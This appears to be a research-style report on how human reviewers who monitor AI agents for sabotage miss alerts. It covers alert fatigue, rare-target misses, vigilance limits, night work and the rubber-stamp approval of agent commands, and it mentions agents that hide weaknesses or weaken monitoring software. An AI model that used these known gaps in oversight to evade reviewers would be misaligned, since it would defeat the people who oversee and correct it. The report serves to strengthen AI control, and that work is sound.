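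Even so, a monitoring team could copy a structured handover at little cost. At 2.5 minutes per case, a reviewer could hand over a dozen open cases in the half-hour overlap that added about 6% to the cost of a seat. The repeat-back is probably the most useful part for AI monitoring, because the departing reviewer can notice if a colleague has heard "strange but harmless" when the message was "strange, and I don't know why".

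### Merged positions at Reagan National Airport

Even when a rota has enough people, some may not be at their posts. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. At the time, one controller in the airport tower was handling both aeroplanes, on the local control position, and helicopters, on a position that was supposed to have its own controller.

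NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, describes how the tower was staffed. Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position should normally have been separate from local control from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays. Staff had combined the two positions at 15:40, and the collision happened at about 20:48. The positions had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day. Nine people were on duty, including trainees, and three fully certified controllers were on a break.

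The board rejected a staff shortage as the reason the tower had combined the two positions, according to the full analysis Homendy (2026) gave Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The tower was below its target staffing level, but it had enough people that evening for the supervisor to fill both positions. Investigators never established why staff had first combined them. The supervisor on duty had inherited the arrangement and called it "standard". In June 2023 the tower dropped its rule requiring a log entry whenever the positions were combined, and in June 2024 it dropped its rule requiring supervisors to log the reason.

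Some controllers preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, and one said it helped to "build a bigger picture" of the traffic. Others valued having a second controller watching and a less crowded radio frequency when the positions were split. Both views are reasonable, and the better arrangement depends on how many aircraft there are.

About 13 minutes before the collision that evening, the controller was handling ten aircraft, and he later said he had been starting to feel a little overwhelmed. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller but did not, because a helicopter left the area and the load eased. Ninety seconds before the collision he had twelve aircraft, five of them helicopters. The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no specific guidance on when to ask for relief.

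The supervisor could have split the positions without a request, but he remembered the tower working one helicopter at a time during the last hour. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, after other duties in the tower, and the board concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. The agreed limit of two hours between breaks applies to controllers but not to supervisors.

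The NTSB treated the combined positions as a secondary cause. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited failures in managing the helicopter routes, the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner. It then listed the workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risk in real time as additional causal factors. The board found that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, and that a dedicated helicopter controller "might" have given the helicopter an earlier and more useful warning.

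A monitoring team could easily repeat this sequence. One reviewer takes over a colleague's queue during a quiet hour, the arrangement becomes normal, and nobody reverses it when alerts pick up, because the supervisor is tired and the busy reviewer hopes the load will ease. The queue model suggests that the team should decide in advance how many waiting alerts require a second reviewer to return, whether or not anyone asks. The team should also log each time it merges queues, and why. For the tower, Homendy recommended a tool to help supervisors assess risk as conditions change, and limits on how long they can work without relief.

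## Too many alerts: what false alarms do to the people who read them

A reviewer with enough time for every alert may still handle alerts badly if almost all of them turn out to be harmless. Security teams call this alert fatigue, meaning that people respond less strongly to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. Much of the effect seems to come from learning that alerts rarely matter, rather than from tiredness, so reviewers will still believe it after they rest.

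### How people learn to discount alerts

New reviewers have little idea how many alerts are real, so they probably read the first ones carefully. With experience they estimate the share that are real, and they gradually come to respond to about that share of alerts. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise laboratory experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The participants responded to the alarms at roughly those rates.

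This strategy is odd because it is neither the most accurate nor the safest. Suppose 25% of alarms are real and a person cannot tell which. Someone who responds to a random 25% of them will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Someone who ignores every alarm will be right 75% of the time, and someone who responds to every alarm will catch all the real ones. In the earlier example, where 0.9% of alerts were real, a reviewer who matched that rate without reading anything would catch about one real alert in 112.

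Reviewers can usually respond better to alarms by checking them. The experiments that Layman and Roden summarise give mixed support to the common view that reviewers gradually shorten these checks because the answer is nearly always the same. When people can verify an alarm, an unreliable system tends to slow them down because they spend time confirming its alarms. When they lack the information to verify it, they tend to accept all the alarms or ignore them all. Shortcuts are therefore most likely where a proper check is slow or impossible, for instance when the only person who can explain an AI agent's odd command is asleep.

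Skipping a check can also be reasonable from the reviewer's point of view. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, L the loss that checking a real one would prevent, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worth it when

p × L > c.

With p at 0.9%, checking an alert is worthwhile only if L, the loss from missing a real problem, is more than 112 times c, the cost of the check. Sabotage at an AI company would cost far more than ten minutes of staff time, so the company should want every alert checked. But the reviewer has to do all the checking, while the company bears most of the loss if sabotage is missed, so they may well disagree about how much checking is enough.

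Tiredness grows with hours of watching and eases with rest, but learned discounting depends on what earlier alerts turned out to be, so longer breaks would do little about it. It is already present at the first alert on a Monday morning. To find out which problem a team has, a manager could check how well people handle alerts in their first hour back after days off. Poor results in that hour would point to learned discounting or a lack of skill.

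### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives. The 99% in the title comes from a lead analyst, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false and that "we still have to look at them".

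The researchers found that people used "false positive" to mean two different things. One is a false alarm, where no security event has taken place. One analyst described a customer who sold a product called a drop table, apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The other is a benign trigger, where the software correctly detects what it was built to detect, but there is an acceptable explanation. For example, a tool may report every computer running an outdated version of Java in a company that has decided to keep that version for business reasons. The interviews suggest that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

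The distinction matters for AI monitoring because the remedies differ. If an automated monitor mistakes an ordinary file copy for an upload, its developers should improve the monitor. If it correctly reports an upload that an employee asked for, detecting uploads more accurately will not help, but access to the employee's instructions might. The analysts wasted several hours because they lacked this kind of context. One team, for example, investigated a surge of network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

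Context can also mislead reviewers. OpenAI's responders in effect treated the port sweep of 27 June as benign because it came from a hacking test. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of alerts with innocent explanations are likely to quickly supply one for the next alert.

Analysts also cope by passing alarms on. Those at outside providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tended to send every suspicious alarm to the customer, partly because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst but leaves the customer to deal with the false alarms. Those who receive an alarm may not act on it. In 2013, a security tool detected thieves' malware at the US retailer Target before they stole customers' card data. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a second SOC in Minneapolis, where staff took no action.

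### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

Interviews cannot establish how common each kind of alert is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted them at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and a nine-member SOC. They took 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring tool, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the SOC's reports on successful attacks.

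The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later part of the period, December 2020 to July 2022, by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

By then software was automatically blocking the source of 45% of alerts, but about 13,764 a day remained. Nine people who each work 32.8 hours a week, as in the earlier staffing example, would have about 11 seconds for each of these alerts if they did nothing else. Nobody could read them all, so the staff must have relied on filters and summaries. The true load was higher, because the data left out alerts from other tools.

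The work was less hopeless than the figure of 0.01% suggests. In November 2021, an attacker broke in through a database account that had no password and used the machine to attack others. The break-in set off 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. Reviewers had to notice that one machine had produced more than a thousand alerts in a few hours, when the average was 0.14 per machine in four hours, rather than find each alert among millions of others. The first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off at 07:11.

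Grouping alerts by machine, or by AI agent, would therefore remove much of the reading, but it can also lose detail. To reduce volume, the centre's monitoring tool already merged alerts when one attacker scanned many machines, and the merged alert did not list the targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only about half of the alerts, and had to recover others from connection logs that the centre kept for just two years. A company that groups its agents' alerts should keep the individual records behind each group.

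Fewer false alarms would not have helped with four of the 11 successful attacks in the four years, because those four were undetectable from the network alerts. The centre is also unusual in giving outside researchers open access to parts of its network, which makes strange connections harder to judge than at most companies.

### Does a higher false-alarm rate make people worse?

Layman and Roden tested this directly at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They recruited 52 people through computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses, and analysed results from 51. Participants played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which somebody logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. One group received 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, while the other received seven real and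 43 false (86%). The researchers did not tell participants these proportions and gave no feedback during the main task.

| Result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in the share of real alarms escalated was not statistically significant. However, each group had about 25 people, and one group had only seven real alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a true fall from 78% to 69%. The result is weak evidence that false alarms don't harm detection.

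The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%, mostly because the second group received many more false alarms. The published averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had received the second group's alarms and escalated them at its own rates, it would have escalated 78% of the seven real ones, or about 5.5, and 28% of the 43 false ones, or about 12. Only 31% of those escalations would have been correct, which is close to the second group's 33%. The second group was apparently about as good as the first at judging each alarm.

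The extra time per alarm is harder to dismiss, and it is evidence against the idea that false alarms always shorten checks. However, the conditions favoured careful checking, because a guide with travel times and other clues was always available and most people finished the main task within half an hour. People in both groups decided faster as they went on, which could be due to practice or fatigue. An experiment this short cannot show what happens after six months of similar alarms.

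An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe, avoids the arithmetical problem. The researchers trained one group on a set of alarms in which 52% were real and another on a set in which 12% were real, then gave both groups the same test, in which 32% were real. The group that had trained on fewer real attacks missed more attacks in the test and also raised more false alarms. Greater reluctance to respond would explain the missed attacks but not the extra false alarms, so this group had probably seen too few attacks to learn what one looks like, and rest would not fix that either.

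False alarms may also teach analysts something useful. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), Roden suggests that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates because the alarms reinforce their sense of what normal activity looks like. This is plausible for a network whose normal activity changes slowly. But AI agents acquire new tools and abilities every few months, so knowledge of what they normally do may go out of date quickly.

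Expectation could also explain some correct decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Some may have understood more than they wrote down. Others may have judged by how such alarms usually turn out, which doesn't work when an alarm is unusual.

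A fixed procedure may help by making reviewers look at the evidence before they judge an alert by what they expect. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, asked ten junior analysts to assess 80 alerts each. One group followed a four-stage process for checking whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, how the affected machine normally behaved and whether an attack had succeeded. These analysts were 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate assessment as those who worked in their own way. The study was small, and an analyst who had helped to design the process apparently also set the correct answers, which may have favoured people who followed it.

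### Alarm limits in control rooms

Refineries and power stations have written limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American national standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines them. It sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console during steady running, treats about two as sub-optimal, and rates anything higher as poor. The stated reason is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.

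The table below converts these rates into alerts per shift, and adds the supercomputing centre's load for comparison.

| Alerts per person | Per hour | Per eight-hour shift | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes (target) | 6 | 48 | 10 minutes |
| Two every ten minutes (sub-optimal) | 12 | 96 | 5 minutes |
| Supercomputing centre, if nine people read every alert | about 330 | about 2,600 | 11 seconds |

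Companies do not always aim for the stricter figure. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system supplier Emerson, includes an example report with a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator (96 per shift). The threshold for action is higher, at 432 a day (144 per shift).

For a reviewer of AI agents, 48 alerts per shift is better treated as a maximum. If each takes ten minutes, the reviewer has no breaks and no spare capacity when several arrive together. In the earlier queue example, three reviewers sharing twelve alerts an hour each handled 32 in a shift, and 44% of alerts still had to wait. About 30 per shift therefore seems a reasonable starting point for ten-minute reviews, though a team would need to lower it if reading an agent's log takes half an hour. At 48 per shift, the 1,009 alerts from a million sessions would take about 21 shifts, enough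 to staff one seat around the clock for a week.

These limits are useful for planning, but they don't measure when people start to miss things. The IChemE Safety Centre describes them as benchmarks for large process plants with central control rooms and advises other industries to set their own. It worked from the third edition of EEMUA 191 (2013), which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has since replaced.

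Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, advises in its control-room guidance *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful and relevant, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Few alerts about AI agents would meet this standard today. An alert that reads "Unusual behaviour, please investigate" does not define a response, and a reviewer has no time to stop an upload that takes four seconds.

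Average alarm rates can hide the periods when alarms matter most. The guidance defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It allows floods for less than 1% of the time, or just under five minutes in an eight-hour shift. HSE reports that staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before an explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994. Over five hours, an operator would receive 30 alarms at the target rate and 300 at the flood threshold of ten every ten minutes.

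An alarm flood is a different problem from distrust of the tools, because many of the alarms may be accurate. One fault can disturb a whole plant and set off more alarms than staff can read, and the alarms do not point to the cause. The IChemE guidance warns that operators may then abandon the alarms and look for the cause another way. An AI company could face the same situation if a faulty shared tool made hundreds of agents misbehave at once. A team that was comfortable with 30 alerts per shift might not cope, and reviewers would need the software to group the alerts by likely cause and put the most serious first.

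### Approving what AI agents do

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face even lower odds that any given request is harmful. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in earlier company data cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*.

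A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only for safety reasons would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's Auto-review, the software that answers such requests in the user's place, approved 99% of them in the snapshot described earlier. Claude Code's users refuse more often than Auto-review, presumably because they sometimes want the agent to do something else. The increase from 93% could mean that people had stopped reading, or that the agent had got better at proposing sensible commands.

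Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when they want to be. But people may reject a plan just because they would prefer to do the work another way. The rejection rate shows that users read plans, but we cannot infer from it how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

Researchers can answer that question by planting a request that they know should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which software decides on the user's behalf, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

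The testers were somewhat selective in what they approved. They refused the dangerous command about four times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general, although the two groups are different people. This difference almost disappeared with repetition. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, compared with the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse.

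Tiredness within the session can hardly explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Other software may have taught them to approve prompts without reading, or they may not have known enough to recognise the danger. The later decline could come from tiredness, or from testers learning that prompts are usually harmless. It could also partly reflect who was tested, because people who approve without reading get through more prompts and so may be more common among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random.

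The testers also had less to lose than most users. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was using the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to repeat the study. Even so, the true figure for working programmers would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

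Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users may pick different modes for different work and because an AI model did the grading.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still chose to receive. Auto mode removes most of those too, and goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Prompts at that point are much more likely to deserve attention, but the experiment did not test whether people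 read them more carefully.

A company without planted requests might judge its reviewers by what happens after they approve something. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to submit twice as many code changes as before, but the share that the firm later reverts, or undoes, stays the same. Its managers might conclude that reviewers were coping with the heavier load, because that share should have risen if reviewers had begun approving obviously broken code.

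That conclusion would be fairly safe for ordinary mistakes, which people usually discover when a program crashes or a customer complains. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and the people most likely to notice may be the same busy reviewers. Developers also often fix a fault with another change, which does not count as a revert. A weakness that an AI agent deliberately hid might cause no visible trouble for months.

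Harmful changes may also be too rare to noticeably affect the revert rate. Suppose a firm normally reverts 2% of its changes and one change in 10,000 contains sabotage. Even if reviewers went from catching every case to missing every case, and the firm later found and reverted them all, the revert rate would rise only from 2% to 2.01%.

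## Rare events, long watches and night work

When a reviewer misses a harmful case, colleagues often blame fatigue, a word that covers three effects with different causes. Even when fresh, people miss targets that rarely appear. They may also miss more as a watch goes on, and they do worse when they are short of sleep or working at hours when the body is normally asleep. A break might help with a long watch, but it won't change how rarely sabotage appears or replace a lost night's sleep.

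### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for targets in displays on a screen and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, after their word for the base rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later experiments that found it in radiologists, US airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

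Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same effect in a task closer to computer security. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant in the 1% group would have met only about three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about any one person, but the pattern across the groups was clear.

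Sawyer and Hancock conclude that as software blocks more attacks, the person checking after it sees fewer and becomes more likely to miss those that remain. Whether this happens in AI control depends on what the software removes. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, the automated monitor raised the reviewer's base rate from one in 100,000 to 0.9%, and fewer false alerts would raise it further. But if the software blocked six of the nine real cases by itself, the reviewer would be left with three among 1,003 alerts, or 0.3%. The company would still be safer overall, but it should expect the reviewer to catch a smaller share of the remaining attacks.

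A high overall rate of problems may not help monitors catch the rarest kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a mobile game about airport screening that included 78 illegal items. Players spotted the 30 rarest, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27% of cases. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Similarly, reviewers of AI agents might regularly catch agents that use a password without permission, but overlook one that is quietly weakening the monitoring software because they have never seen an agent do that.

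### A worse eye or a stricter threshold

A reviewer who starts to miss more harmful cases may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or may want stronger evidence before calling anything harmful. Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case produces evidence of harm in the reviewer's mind. Harmful cases produce more evidence on average, but some harmless cases produce more than some harmful ones. The reviewer calls a case harmful when the evidence passes a threshold.

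Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The standard measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A reviewer with a higher d′ is better at telling real alerts from false ones, and one with a higher c has a stricter threshold for calling an alert real. The table applies these measures to three imaginary reviewers, who each read the 9 real and 1,000 false alerts from the earlier example.

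| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Real alerts escalated | False alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At their best | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 | 8.1 | 100 |
| Stricter threshold | 75% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 30 |
| Worse eye | 75% | 25% | 1.3 | 0 | 6.8 | 250 |

The last two reviewers miss the same number of real alerts, so a manager has to compare their false alarms as well to tell them apart. If a reviewer is too strict about what to escalate, the manager can change the rule, for instance by requiring escalation whenever nobody can explain a command within ten minutes, and can make sure that nobody suffers for a false alarm. A reviewer who is worse at telling real alerts from harmless ones needs sleep, training or more information about each case. Telling that person to escalate more would catch some extra real alerts but add many more false alarms.

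Rarity seems to act mainly on the threshold, and a stricter threshold is what the theory recommends to someone who wants to be right as often as possible. With base rate b, such a person should say "harmful" only when the evidence is at least

((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one. If both errors cost the same, this number is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. The first reviewer in the table would then go from missing 10% of harmful cases to missing about 70%, with no loss of skill. To keep the original threshold at a 1% base rate, the reviewer must treat a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm. For sabotage that is probably right, though reviewers may give misses less weight than the company does, as they may when deciding whether to check an alert.

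Real searches complicate the calculation. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless cases. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, argues that this is wrong for X-ray images of bags. Professional screeners in one of her experiments had higher d′ scores when threats were rarer, and it is hard to see why rarity would make anyone's eyes better. Buser prefers a related measure,

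dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)),

where s allows for evidence that varies more among harmful cases. She estimated s at 0.65. Suppose a reviewer with that value starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, then becomes stricter until false alarms fall to 3%. Hits fall to 81% and dₐ does not change, but d′ rises from 2.6 to 2.8. A company that used d′ would congratulate this reviewer on improving. Nobody seems to have estimated s for agent logs, so a monitoring team should look at both rates and be suspicious of small changes in a single score.

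The threshold may not explain every miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Someone whose mind is wandering is unlikely to be weighing evidence against a threshold. In some simple laboratory tasks, people also answer too quickly but catch the mistake if they can take back their last response, so an undo button for dismissed alerts would be a useful precaution and easy to add.

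Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one improved detection. It interspersed the rare-target trials with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, as would be expected if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Airports similarly add images of fictional threats to a small share of real bags.

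In all these experiments, people looked at pictures or short messages, whereas reading an agent's log takes minutes. The effect probably carries over to logs, because it depends on what people expect to find and has appeared in tasks as different as driving and email. But we can't assume the same 30% miss rate, because a log reader who follows a written procedure may be less free to stop searching early than somebody glancing at a display.

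### How long can someone keep watching?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force (RAF) noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth followed this up with a laboratory test, published in 1948. RAF observers watched a clock hand that moved in small steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their performance dropped after half an hour of a two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*.

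European airports may not keep a screener on X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time. Buser, citing an airport security expert, traces this limit to laboratory studies of vigilance, since there was little research on X-ray screening itself.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the limit with 71 professional screeners, who each did two one-hour sessions. An eighth of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked straight through. Sensitivity did not fall over the hour in either group, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to detection, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. When threats were rarer, screeners raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes. They knew from the start how common threats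 would be, but apparently had to experience that frequency before they adjusted.

A laboratory can't reproduce the responsibility of the real job, so the team next studied screeners at an airport. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour and 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Over four months the two groups inspected 436,512 images and found almost the same share of the planted test images, 85.5% and 85.7%. Among the screeners with longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when they worked through images unusually fast. Buser and colleagues also describe a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute saw their hit rate fall from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

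The airport study does not show that anyone can safely watch for an hour. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Most of those who answered a survey said the work became difficult after 30 to 40 minutes, and Buser and colleagues propose the same limit. But differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, hour of the day and date combined. Airports might therefore catch more threats by choosing and training screeners carefully than by shortening their sessions.

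The largest study, by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, analysed the breast-screening X-rays of about 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts who mostly chose their own breaks. The experts detected cancer at the same rate over as many as 200 cases in a row, which would take about two hours at the median reading time. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, and they spent less time on each case. In half the sample, two experts had read each batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end of a batch cannot explain it.

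As they went on, the experts probably became stricter but dropped mostly weak recalls, so they didn't miss more cancers. Stricter reading may not always be so safe. In Norway, where 148 radiologists read images from 610,104 women, cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian radiologists had less room to become stricter before missing more cancers, although the two groups of women also differed.

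The 30-minute rule therefore fails for at least some work in which people set their own pace and the evidence stays in view. Mackworth's observers had only an instant to catch the double jump and could miss it by glancing away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments and medical images, which remain until the expert moves on. The rule has more support for fleeting signals and forced-pace work, but even there the evidence is mixed, since a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline.

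How long someone can monitor AI agents without a break depends a good deal on what the screen shows. Opening one alert at a time and reading a stored log is something like reading a mammogram, while watching commands scroll past from a dozen live agents is much more like Mackworth's test. A company should avoid creating live-watching jobs if it can, and where it can't, half an hour is a sensible limit. For log reading, there is no good reason to force a break every 20 or 30 minutes, and an interruption halfway through a long log could do harm. Reviewers should be free to stop when they notice they are tired. A backlog would be a worse sign than a long time on the task, because the X-ray screeners' hit rates fell when they were rushing.

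Breaks may also change the threshold. English experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and the rate then gradually fell again. If log readers behave similarly, an alert that arrives just after lunch is slightly more likely to be escalated than the same alert an hour later.

### Lost sleep and the hour of the day

The airport study covered sessions between 04:00 and 20:00, and most breast screening takes place in office hours, so results from these settings are not good evidence that a company's staff will read alerts reliably at three in the morning.

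Night work does seem to reduce people's ability to detect targets, a loss that a new escalation rule would not reverse. In an experiment on simulated shift work, *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, volunteers did visual search tasks on day shifts and then on night shifts. At night they responded more slowly and made more mistakes, even though they spent less time on each item. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets, fell most sharply on the first night, though only in the harder of two tasks.

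Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, studied sleep-laboratory technicians, whose ordinary job is to watch through the night. They tested 20 technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. Average reaction time rose by only 13%, but lapses of attention rose by 425%. Tired people can respond almost normally most of the time and then briefly not at all, so a manager who tracks average response times would hardly notice the lapses. The study had no day-shift group, so its results don't separate the effect of the time of day from that of 12 hours of work.

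Accident records cover far more workers. Folkard and Tucker, in *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), reviewed the evidence and concluded that safety declines over successive night shifts, with more hours on duty and with more time since the last break. A later meta-analysis pooled 29 studies of workplace accidents and injuries:

| Comparison | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
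| Night shift against morning shift | 1.36 | 1.15–1.60 |
| Afternoon or evening shift against morning shift | 1.12 | 0.76–1.64 |
| Fourth night in a row against the first | 1.36 | 1.14–1.62 |
| Fourth morning in a row against the first | 1.09 | 0.90–1.32 |
| Shifts longer than 12 hours | 1.34 | 1.04–1.51 |

A relative risk of 1.36 means 36% more injuries. The figures for afternoons and for successive mornings are compatible with no increase. Risk rose substantially after the ninth hour on duty.

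Other researchers have found similar risks for long days. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, put the relative risk of an incident at 1.24 for people who work more than 12 hours a day. Findings on night work are less consistent. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* reports that hospital employees had no extra injuries during night shifts, but had 33% higher odds of injury during a shift that followed a night shift. Someone who covers a night and returns for a day shift may therefore be more of a concern on the day shift.

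Injury is a poor proxy for a missed alert. Nurses get hurt lifting patients and factory workers get hurt by machines, while reading logs carries little physical risk. The injury figures show that night workers are less alert or less careful, but nobody should use the 36% figure as the increase in a reviewer's miss rate when making calculations about AI control.

Some skilled work also holds up after too little sleep. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which experienced oil-refinery operators slept for about three and a half hours and then ran a simulated distillation process. Their performance did not change significantly. Practised routines may hold up better than a search for something unfamiliar. Reading an agent's log involves both, but the search is more important.

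Accidents increase over successive nights, which favours short blocks of night shifts, but search was worst on the first night, and short blocks mean more first nights. About five people share a round-the-clock seat, so each works 1.4 nights a week on average. In blocks of three, each would start a run of nights roughly every 15 days, and a third of all nights would be somebody's first. Blocks of three seem a reasonable compromise, because nobody works a fourth night and the company could leave the first night's hardest cases to the day shift if those cases can wait.

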